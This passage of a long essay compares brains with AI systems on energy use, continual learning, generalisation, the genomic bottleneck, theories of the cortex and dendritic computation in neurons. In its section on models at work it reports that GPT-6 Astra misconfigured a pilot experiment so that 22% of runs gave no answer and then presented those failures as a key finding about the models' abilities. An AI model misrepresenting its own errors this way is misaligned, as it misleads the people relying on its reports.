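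But Meta trained the model once and anyone can copy it, while every person has to learn to read from scratch. Once the model has done the work of 6,000 people, its training has used less energy per worker than a person's brain uses while growing up.

The energy needed to use a model is a separate matter. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini models took 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. That is far more energy than a person needs to name the capital of France, but almost certainly less than a person needs to read and summarize a long document.

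For longer work, the useful quantity is

energy per completed task = energy per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day, about as much energy as 670 median Gemini requests. An AI agent on a day-long programming task can easily make hundreds of requests, most of them much longer than the median, and if half its attempts fail, the energy used per finished task doubles. The brain probably still uses less energy, though not by the factor of thousands that the training figures suggest. The comparison also understates the person's energy use, because the whole body uses about 100 watts and the person usually works in a heated building.

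*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, attributes much of the difference to hardware. AI developers simulate a network on digital chips, whereas a brain's tissue does the computing directly, down to the level of molecules. The report argues that analog chips, which compute with continuously varying voltages or currents, could do something similar.

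In a data centre, a developer can make up for inefficient hardware by buying more electricity, but a robot has to carry its power supply. A two-kilowatt-hour battery would run a single 700-watt chip for less than three hours, even if the robot used no power to move. Better energy efficiency would therefore give some machines abilities they could not otherwise have, as the definition of a trick requires.

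### Continual learning

Fellous and colleagues point out that animals learn over seconds, hours and years, whereas a language model's weights change only during training. Continuing to adjust them afterwards tends to damage what the model learned before.

A unit with two weights can show why a network forgets when it learns things in sequence. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1, using weights of ½ and ½. Now it has to learn to output 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Because the second input is 0, gradient descent changes only w₁, lowering it to 0. The new answer is right, but the old one has fallen from 1 to ½. The unit could have fit both examples with weights of 0 and 1, and it would have found those weights if training had alternated between the two.

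In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem in a network that learned to add one to various numbers and then learned to add two. Training on the second set of sums soon erased what the network had learned from the first. Developers can avoid this by mixing old examples in with the new, as DeepMind's Atari player did with its stored frames. That works when they are preparing a new version of a model, but it is a clumsy way to let a model remember what one user has just taught it.

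People also forget, and most adults could not pass the exams they took at 16. But learning a new skill, such as skiing, does not usually make them forget an old one, such as French. Fellous and colleagues attribute this to sleep, when the brain consolidates each day's memories with little disturbance to older ones.

This gap is hard to measure, partly because developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. One set of weights can serve millions of users at once, and a company can test it before release. A model that changed with every conversation would need a separate copy for each user, and nobody could be sure how it would behave next month. Saved notes and long inputs also partly make up for fixed weights. They work well for facts, such as a client's address, but skills are harder to write down, which is why a new employee with an excellent handbook still takes months to become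 good at the job.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this ability should change what developers aim for. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagined releasing an AI like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of this AI could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do.

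### Physical skill in unfamiliar settings

Robots can become very dexterous after enough practice. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube by training it in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It could then solve the cube about 60% of the time from an average scramble. But Sutskever told Patel that people are far better at picking up a new physical skill quickly in the real world, and that training a robot to do the same seemed very out of reach.

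Driving gives a rough idea of the difference. A teenager can learn the basics in about ten hours, or 300 miles at 30 miles an hour. By 2020, Waymo's self-driving cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads and more than ten billion in simulation. Many of those miles were for testing, and Waymo needed its cars to be safe without anyone at the wheel, a higher standard than a learner has to meet. The teenager also has some 16 years of practice at seeing and moving. Sutskever recalled being very excited about cars at five, when he could probably already recognise them well enough to drive.

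Robots have become better at working in new places. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made mistakes. It had learned from recordings in about a hundred other homes and from images and text on the web. The web data matter because, as Gwern notes, robots have gained a great deal from models trained without bodies, whereas training on robot data has not made models better at other things. If having a body were the key to intelligence, one would expect the opposite.

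Fellous and colleagues disagree, and hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence. They argue that animals are the only agreed examples of it, and all animals have bodies. This argument is weak, because the same reasoning would show that a metabolism is necessary too. Their more practical suggestion is to control robots in layers, as the human motor system does, with spinal reflexes that take milliseconds and cortical plans that cover much longer periods. Such a robot might recover from a stumble before its planning system had detected it.

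### Where models fall short at work

Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, so the research group Epoch AI has tried giving models its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early attempt in 2026, in which AI agents failed all the regular tasks that one of the group's researchers gave them. By October, the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

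Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) covers the November round, in which none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

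In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and was given many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, describes a similar experience in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). From one request, the model turned a small light-up keyboard into a games console, although he could find no public instructions for doing so. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by W. H. Auden, its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but found none of them on its own.

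In most of these cases the model could do the work but misjudged the result. Sutskever's possible explanation is based on his view that people have a very robust value function, a running estimate of future reward like the V in temporal-difference learning. A learner driver can tell at once that a turn went badly, without an instructor's feedback. He described a patient who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate and good at puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suspects that evolution built emotions into the human value function. But he also said that a model can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly.

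The trend suggests that these shortfalls are differences in degree that are disappearing, rather than signs of a missing principle. The models Epoch tested went from failing everything to meeting most of the requirements within a year, though the tasks changed during that time. Epoch has dropped one charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, scoring higher than an earlier trend predicted.

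The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, seems to be evidence against this. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* put the figure at under 5% in mid-2026. Those results came before the autumn's models. A pass-or-fail score can also stay low and barely move while a model gets steadily closer to completing whole projects. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes 36% of projects without a mistake. At 99%, it finishes 82%.

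Better evidence would come from work that nobody has trained the models to do. Sutskever suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, design training tasks that resemble the tests they hope to do well on. If so, scores will rise faster on what developers test than on other work. But if the models' judgment improves just as fast in fields they haven't been trained for, a missing principle would have little left to explain.

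### Do models generalise worse than people?

Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he says today's models are a more extreme version of the first.

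His argument that a principle is missing depends on what evolution could have prepared people for. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so children may learn these skills quickly because of built-in knowledge. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have built in such knowledge. If people learn them quickly and reliably too, he concludes, people probably just have better machine learning. He says he has opinions about what the principle is, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than most researchers assume, which would make the principle harder to use.

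People's ability to learn recent skills is weak evidence that the brain has a general learning ability. Reading is only about 5,000 years old, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has shown that it takes over a part of the visual cortex that evolved to recognise other things. Mathematics may likewise use older abilities to judge quantity and space. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, offers another explanation in Patel's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suspects that the brain evolved many specific training signals, which switch on at different ages and determine what different regions learn. Such signals could help children learn subjects that didn't exist when the brain evolved, by making them want to learn from people who know those subjects.

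The results of 2026 count against part of Sutskever's case. A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, so one that helps to solve it has generalised in some important sense. So has a model that masters games without instructions. But these results don't show that the models learned efficiently. A model trained on far more mathematics than any person could read may generalise well because almost any problem is close to something it has seen.

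The human brain may also learn from less data simply because it is bigger. It has about 600 times as many connections as GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had weights. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that larger networks need fewer examples to reach the same performance. Gwern goes further, proposing that brains are enormously oversized networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied sets of data. That would make them slow to become good and poor at memorising, but eventually good at generalising. He rates his proposal "unlikely", but it could be tested by training a model with trillions of weights for relatively few steps. If that worked, engineers would have closed much of the data gap by scaling existing networks differently.

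## Why think evolution found something engineers have missed?

The gaps in data, energy and adaptability could all have ordinary explanations, such as the brain's size or its hardware. People who infer a missing principle usually rely on a longer argument:

1. Brains show that general intelligence is possible on modest resources.
2. The design of a brain has to fit in the genome, so the core method must be compact.
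3. Humans and chimpanzees differ little genetically, yet the human brain produced science.
4. The cortex looks much the same everywhere, which suggests one general method of learning.
5. Current AI lacks that method.
6. Engineers could extract it and build it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, made one of the fullest cases for this view in 2025. He thinks the missing method is the cortex's learning algorithm. He also thinks it would be dangerous, and hopes the people looking for it keep failing to find it.

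### Intelligence on modest resources

General intelligence can run on 20 watts, as it does in the human brain, but how much computation it takes is much less certain. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would probably take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Over the first 20 years of life, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, that adds up to between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. On these figures, a brain reaches adulthood using somewhere between 3,000 times less computation than GPT-4's training and three times more.

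Byrnes guesses that an AI using the cortex's method would need 1,000 times less computation to train than GPT-4, and could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. Spread over 20 years, that computation is about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The middle of the range would imply a saving of about 30 times.

The comparison also leaves out evolution. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, treats a lifetime's learning as the inner of two loops. The outer loop is natural selection, which has acted on the experiences of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution could pass on only as much information as the genome can hold.

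### What fits in the genome

At two bits for each of its 3.1 billion base pairs, the human genome can hold at most 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. A list of them would have to name the target of each one from among some 10¹¹ neurons, which takes log₂10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Very small animals don't have this problem. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds 200 million. A mammal's genome has room only for rules about how neurons connect, but these can be very short.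 For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size.

Byrnes thinks the rules for the cortex mostly build a general learner whose connections start out random. Zador draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. He thinks animals owe most of their abilities to innate wiring rather than to an undiscovered learning algorithm. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their own species even when raised by another species. Either a learning algorithm or a set of wiring rules could be a biological trick, but copying the learning algorithm would achieve much less if animals' abilities come mostly from the wiring rules.

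Shuvaev and Zador's group tested the idea of a bottleneck in artificial networks. They trained a network with 636,010 weights to read handwritten digits, and used a second network, with about 2,000 parameters, as its genome. Each unit in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, and the small network calculated the strength of the connection between any two units from their labels. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce the large one's weights. The small network could then generate a large one that read 94% of digits correctly before the large one had any training, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training.

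In a harder test with colour photographs, the generated networks again started far ahead, but then learned no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same level. Reusing only the first layer did help on a new set of images, where the network reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied that layer uncompressed. So the experiments support Zador's account of innate ability better than his hope that the bottleneck would lead to rapid learning, which AI needs more.

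A common objection is that a genome does not build a brain by itself. Cells read it with machinery that the egg already contains, and development depends on conditions in the womb. For this reason, *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that genomic "encoding" is a metaphor. A computer program can be short because it calls on a large library, and the genome relies on physics and chemistry in the same way. For example, it contains the sequence of a protein but no instructions for folding it. The genome's 775 megabytes could therefore understate the information in the brain's design.

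But most of that machinery isn't specific to brains. Yeast cells read their DNA in much the same way. An engineer who wants the algorithm that proteins carry out doesn't need to reproduce how they fold. The objection would matter a great deal to someone trying to grow a brain, but less to someone looking for a principle that works outside living tissue.

A bigger weakness is the word "compact", because the genome is tiny compared with a finished brain but far larger than it would need to be to describe a single principle. At 40 characters a line, its 775 megabytes would hold about 19 million lines of computer code. Many biologists think only about a tenth of the genome does anything, and that tenth also has to describe the rest of the body. Even so, it could leave room for hundreds of thousands of lines about the brain, whereas a programmer can write a basic transformer and its training procedure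 in a few hundred. So even if the genome is too small to hold a vast store of innate facts, it could still hold a design made of a thousand separate tricks that are of little use on their own.

### From apes to science

The chimpanzee genome published in 2005 differs from the human one in about 35 million single letters, or 1.2%. Roughly half of those changes happened in the human line, and most of them probably do nothing. More complete genomes published in 2025 revealed larger differences, with at least an eighth of the sequence not lining up neatly, much of it in repetitive regions. The two lines separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for a new way of learning to evolve. Yet people later invented farming, computers and rockets, for which evolution can't have prepared them. Byrnes concludes that one brain design was general enough for all of it without modification.

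But if evolution changed so little, chimpanzees probably have the method too. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle absent in mice. According to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026), primates have almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice, although the species still differ substantially. Something else must explain why only humans do science, and the obvious candidate is brain size.

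*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Her laboratory had developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples. The human cortex had looked overdeveloped because it makes up more than 80% of the brain's mass. But it contains only 19% of the brain's neurons, about the same share as in other mammals (*Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, 2014).

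Primates also pack their neurons densely. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh more than 30 kilograms. Humans are simply the primates with the most neurons, about three times as many as gorillas or orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. This increase may not have required many mutations. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes it mainly to the brain continuing its fast fetal growth into infancy, because the activity of a few regulators changed.

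Total size can't be the whole explanation. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had under seven billion, whereas the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. The number of cortical neurons looks like a better measure because it puts humans ahead of elephants, but it may not put them ahead of whales. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex. According to *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (2005), the anthropologist Ralph Holloway thinks the reorganisation of the brain mattered at least as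 much as its growth.

Culture probably explains a good deal of the rest. Nobody who grew up without language or other people has ever invented much. Our species is about 300,000 years old and spent nearly all of that time without farming or science. Even farming built on thousands of years in which foragers burned land and encouraged useful plants.

Byrnes replies that children can do more than absorb a culture. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils had no common sign language, so they created one with its own grammar. This is strong evidence that children don't just imitate. But they created the language as a group, with younger pupils building on what older ones had started, so it also shows how much a culture can add to what one brain can do.

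The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence for a specifically human trick. It fits better with an old method, common to many mammals, that became far more powerful once humans had more neurons and a language to pass on what they learned. AI might still lack that old method.

### One cortex, one way of learning?

The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the cortex performs the same basic operation everywhere. Most of it has six layers, and each layer has similar types of neurons and connections in the regions that handle sight, sound and touch. Byrnes counts about 100 million repeating units in the cortex.

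Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) collects evidence for this view. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That part developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, like those Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. These findings would be hard to explain if each region came with a fixed program for its own sense.

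A commenter on the essay objected that specialised brain regions sit in mostly the same places in everyone, and that damage to one can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Cannell answered that damage to the hardware also destroys whatever software it has learned. He could have added that the optic nerves lead to the same place in everyone, so the same regions would learn to see even if all regions began identical.

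Other findings are harder for him to explain. Zador notes that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them. He also describes how young rats form a mental map on their first trip outside the nest. The rats are born with the tendency to make maps but learn what each map contains. The cortex may similarly be a general learner with innate hints about what to attend to.

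Similar anatomy alone would be poor evidence for a single method, because the thousands of identical cores in a graphics chip can run completely different programs. The ferrets, whose same tissue learned a different job, are more persuasive. Even so, the cortex may not contain the whole method, since it works closely with deeper brain structures. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes himself distinguishes a learning system from a mostly innate steering system that supplies its goals.

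### Does AI already have the method?

Byrnes and Cannell both think the genome specifies a general learner, and that the cortex makes up most of it. Cannell believes AI researchers already had something very similar in 2015.

His "universal learning machine" starts with a rough initial model of the world, a built-in measure of what is good, and a general procedure for learning. It learns nearly everything else from experience. He took the success of deep learning as evidence that simple networks trained by gradient descent were such machines. He predicted that human-level AI could arrive around the time developers could train networks with as much computing power as a brain. He expected new architectural ideas to be minor additions. Much of the progress since has come from scaling, as he expected.

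Byrnes thinks this kind of progress has a limit. In his view, language models get most of their power by imitating human writing, so they become capable quickly but struggle to go beyond what people already know. He doubts that any improvement to them will let them found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Very few people could do this alone, but groups of people have done it without outside help.

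Models have now helped to solve open mathematical problems, though, so human knowledge is not a firm limit on what they can do. Training on tasks with checkable answers apparently lets them go beyond the text they learned from. Byrnes's argument is stronger for work that is hard to check, such as deciding which of several findings matters most. Epoch AI also found the models weakest at this kind of work.

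Zador's 2019 argument has proved less accurate. He wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Language models soon passed four-year-olds in most of language and reasoning with a structure that owes almost nothing to the brain, though his example of stalking prey is less dated.

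Several language model designs quite different from the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, roughly match transformers of similar size but don't clearly beat them. Cannell's side can take this as evidence that the choice of design matters little once a network is a good general learner. Byrnes's side can respond that all of these designs learn by gradient descent on the same kind of text, so they would share any limit that comes from learning that way.

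The brain's learning rule could settle the question, but nobody knows what it is. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* disputes the long-held view of many scientists that backpropagation is incompatible with biology, and points to long-standing proposals for reconciling the two. If the brain does approximate backpropagation, then AI already has an important part of the cortex's method. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, though LeCun and others still consider it a dead end on its own.

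### Could engineers extract it?

Byrnes says neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the cortex do. Some come with simulations, but only toy ones with no practical use. He argues that a complete and correct theory could be turned into a program with all the abilities of a real cortex, so there must be a method that no one has discovered yet.

We would also expect decades of research to have failed if there were no single method to find. A theory of the cortex might be a long list of cell types and special cases that work only together. Nothing about evolution required the learning method to be separate from the parts that, say, prevent seizures or supply cells with oxygen.

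Even a correct simulation might not look impressive at first. A child needs years of experience, much of it arranged by adults, before it can do anything that would interest an engineer. Researchers could discard the right algorithm because they trained it too briefly or in too poor an environment. Byrnes accepts that someone would have to build a suitable environment but expects this to be easy. He suggests using existing virtual worlds plus free access to the internet.

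### Tricks or workarounds?

Evolution had to work within limits that engineers don't face. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs billions of cycles in that time. A synapse can respond only to the signals that reach it, whereas a training program can read and change any weight in the network. The brain also has to run on the energy the animal gets from food.

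Much of what brains do may be a way of coping with these limits. For example, neurons may use spikes because a steady voltage fades along a thin fibre, while a pulse that renews itself can travel a metre. An engineer who copied spikes onto an ordinary chip would take on their disadvantages without having the problem that spikes solve.

The usual answer is that tight limits can force evolution to find good methods. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could apparently have given us a larger one. He suspects that a small genome helps because it favours general rules over narrow ones.

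Shuvaev and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a simulated cheetah to run. Ordinary networks often moved it forward in strange ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. Networks generated from a compressed "genome" about a fifth of their size made it run normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, these networks adapted much faster, because the ordinary ones first had to unlearn their strange movements.

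Engineers can use a limit like this without knowing more about the brain. They already remove unneeded weights from trained networks, often cutting 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. Whether a biological workaround is worth copying depends on whether the machine has the same problem. Mechanisms that compensate for slow neurons are probably the least promising, since chips are millions of times faster.

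## Could the trick lie inside the single neuron?

A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and applies one simple function to the total. A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, which respond to some of them before any signal reaches the cell body. Some neuroscientists think AI lost something important when engineers left dendrites out.

### How dendrites process inputs

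If dendrites only carried voltage passively, like cables, the outer ones would have little effect on the cell body. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues measured how much a steady voltage fades along the main dendrite of a human cortical neuron (*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, 2020). The voltage drops to 37% of its starting value over 195 micrometres, so less than 5% of a steady signal from 600 micrometres away would reach the cell body.

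Dendrites compensate with channels that let in more current when the local voltage is already high. The NMDA receptor, for instance, lets in much current only if another neuron has just released a chemical signal onto it and the voltage across the surrounding membrane is already high. A few dozen inputs close together on one branch can therefore reinforce one another and set off a local spike, whereas the effects of the same inputs scattered across the cell would roughly add up.

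Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* describes how the neuroscientists Bartlett Mel and Yiota Poirazi came to see a single neuron as a network with two layers:

y = F(Σⱼ vⱼ g(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ))

The inner sum adds up the inputs on branch j, and g is the branch's response to that total. The number vⱼ sets how strongly the branch affects the cell body, and F determines whether the neuron fires. If g were linear, the formula would reduce to an ordinary weighted sum. But suppose a branch spikes only when at least three of its inputs are active. Then three active inputs on one branch can make the neuron fire, while three spread across different branches have no effect. An ordinary unit with equal weights would respond the same way in both cases.

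### A dendrite that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, the task the perceptron couldn't learn, means firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. A standard unit, which fires at every total above its threshold, can't do this because if either input alone passes the threshold, both together do too. A unit whose response peaks and then falls can do it if both inputs have a weight of 1 and the unit responds strongly to a total of 1 and weakly to 0 or 2. The four possible input combinations give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the unit responds strongly only when exactly one input is on.

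Gidon and colleagues found dendrites with a response of this shape in the human cortex. In slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours, they placed one electrode in a neuron's dendrite and another in its cell body. Current into the dendrite set off calcium spikes, which were largest when the current was just strong enough to cause them and shrank as it increased. On the average curve for 12 dendrites, a current 39% above the threshold reduced the spike to about 37% of its peak.

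In one neuron, injecting 260 or 275 picoamps into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but smaller and larger currents did not. This pattern was fairly rare, appearing in 4 of the 12 cells whose dendrites spiked repeatedly and could make the cell body fire. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire.

The exclusive-or result comes from a simulation. The researchers gave a digital neuron two groups of 25 synapses on the same part of its dendrite. Either group alone set off a large spike, but both together produced only a small one. This makes it plausible that human dendrites compute exclusive-or, but the recordings don't show them doing so with natural inputs.

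The ability adds little to AI by itself. Three ordinary units can compute exclusive-or if one detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the third subtracts the second result from the first. Poirazi, who helped build the simulation, told Quanta Magazine that two dendrites could already do it together, and wondered why a neuron would need more complicated parts. Engineers have had units with a peaked response since at least 1988, when David Broomhead and David Lowe published their radial basis function networks. These units work well on some small problems but have never replaced ordinary ones in large systems.

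### How much artificial network equals one neuron?

A neuron does more than exclusive-or, so a fairer measure would cover everything it does. Beniaguev (2023) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large output cell in the rat cortex. The work appears in the thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, which includes a 2021 paper with Idan Segev and Michael London. The networks received the same incoming spikes as the simulated cell and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. They needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell well.

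*Functional Connectome* (2022) reports that the best imitator of one neuron had seven hidden layers of 128 units, or 896 units in total. When the simulated cell had no NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. So most of the difficulty came from the way neighbouring inputs reinforce each other.

This result measures how hard the neuron is to imitate with one particular kind of network. It doesn't show that one neuron is equivalent to a deep network, though people often read it that way. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) reports matching the same type of cell with a better design that has only a few thousand parameters, where the earlier networks needed millions. Its unit adds up inputs branch by branch, passes the totals through a small network, and stores the results in several memories that fade at different rates. The earlier networks probably reproduced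 those fading memories inefficiently, using most of their parameters to do it.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned the imitation test into a comparison between species. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat neurons, taking three from each of four depths of the cortex, and trained a three-layer network of fixed size to imitate each one. The worse the imitation, the more complex they judged the neuron to be:

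complexity = ½ log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − A))

A is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't. An A of 0.999 gives a complexity of 0, and an A of 0.9 gives 1.

Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22. Dendritic area alone explained 74% of the variation between cells, and the more sharply nonlinear response of human NMDA receptors also contributed. The averages convert back to an A of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons. The small network ranked the moments well for both species, though its error was about twice as large for the human cells. It would still miss some spikes, because the neurons fired only about once a second. The simulations also left out active channels in the dendrites, such as those behind Gidon's calcium spikes, so they may understate what human neurons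 do.

The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026) suggests that the work could inspire AI built from units that are themselves deep. But a twofold difference in error is weak support for that title. It looks like a difference of degree between neurons of the same general kind, and people also have far more of these neurons than rats do.

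### Dendrites in working brains

Slices and simulations can't show whether animals use these abilities. Recording from a dendrite in a moving animal is hard because dendrites are only about a micrometre wide and because spikes from the cell body spread back into them. In 2026 two groups published such recordings in *Science*.

Attila Losonczy's group recorded voltages in the hippocampus of mice running through virtual environments for rewards. According to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power*, the dendrites mostly matched the cell body in familiar places. In a new place, some dendrites began to represent the location first, and the cell body did so after more exploration. When the researchers moved the reward in a familiar place, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of the old pattern. The Transmitter's *dendrites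 compute independently of cell body* calls these the first findings in living animals to support the theory that dendrites have a separate role in computation.

Xu Ninglong's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied a more abstract task. In *Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained mice to judge sounds as high or low by choosing left or right for a water reward. The boundary between high and low occasionally moved without warning, so sounds in the middle of the range now called for the opposite choice. The mice could learn the new boundary only by finding out which choices earned water. Each mouse needed about two months of training, according to the *China Science Daily* article *为AI发展带来新启示，我国科学家破解大脑决策“微观密码”* (郑, 2026).

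The researchers recorded calcium signals from the upper dendrite and the cell body of the same neurons in the auditory cortex. The dendrites mainly carried the rule that the mouse had inferred, while the cell bodies mainly carried the sound. Both carried signals related to the mouse's choice. When the team used light to switch on nearby cells that inhibit the dendrites, the choice signal in the cell body weakened significantly. Scheib and colleagues found a related division in mice that licked at water ports. The dendrites responded mostly to the sound that told the mouse where to lick, while activity in the cell bodies was more often timed to the tongue's movements.

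Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) reports that the experiments showed a single neuron to be a microcomputer. The recordings do show that different parts of one neuron carry different information, and that the dendrite's activity affects the result. But an ordinary unit can do the sorting in Xu's task. Number the sounds 1 to 8 from low to high. Suppose the boundary lies between 3 and 4 under one rule and between 5 and 6 under the other, and let r be 0 for the first rule and 1 for the second. A unit that fires when

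sound − 2r > 3.5

gives the right answer every time. It fires for sounds 4 and above under the first rule, and for 6 and above under the second.

The hard part of the task is working out which rule applies, and other neurons may have done that before passing the rule to the dendrites that carry it. Silencing those dendrites would then weaken the choice signal because the cell body had lost an important input, as would happen in an ordinary unit. Evidence that the dendrites infer the rule would have to show that their inputs don't already contain it.

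### Richer units in artificial networks

Xu thinks AI could still benefit. He told 郑 that units with several compartments could process different inputs separately, so networks would need fewer layers and less energy, and new information would be less likely to overwrite old. His team also said that turning the biology into usable technology will take a lot of work across disciplines.

Learning different skills in separate branches of a neuron could, in principle, keep new learning from overwriting old. If one branch learns French and another learns to ski, changing the second need not damage the first. But the network needs a way to select the right branch, and engineers can already get the same separation by giving different tasks different parts of an ordinary network.

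In 2025, Spyridon Chavlis and Poirazi tested networks in which each neuron has several artificial dendrites, and each dendrite receives only a limited sample of the input image. The networks matched or beat conventional ones on several image-recognition tests with far fewer parameters, and were less prone to memorising their training examples.

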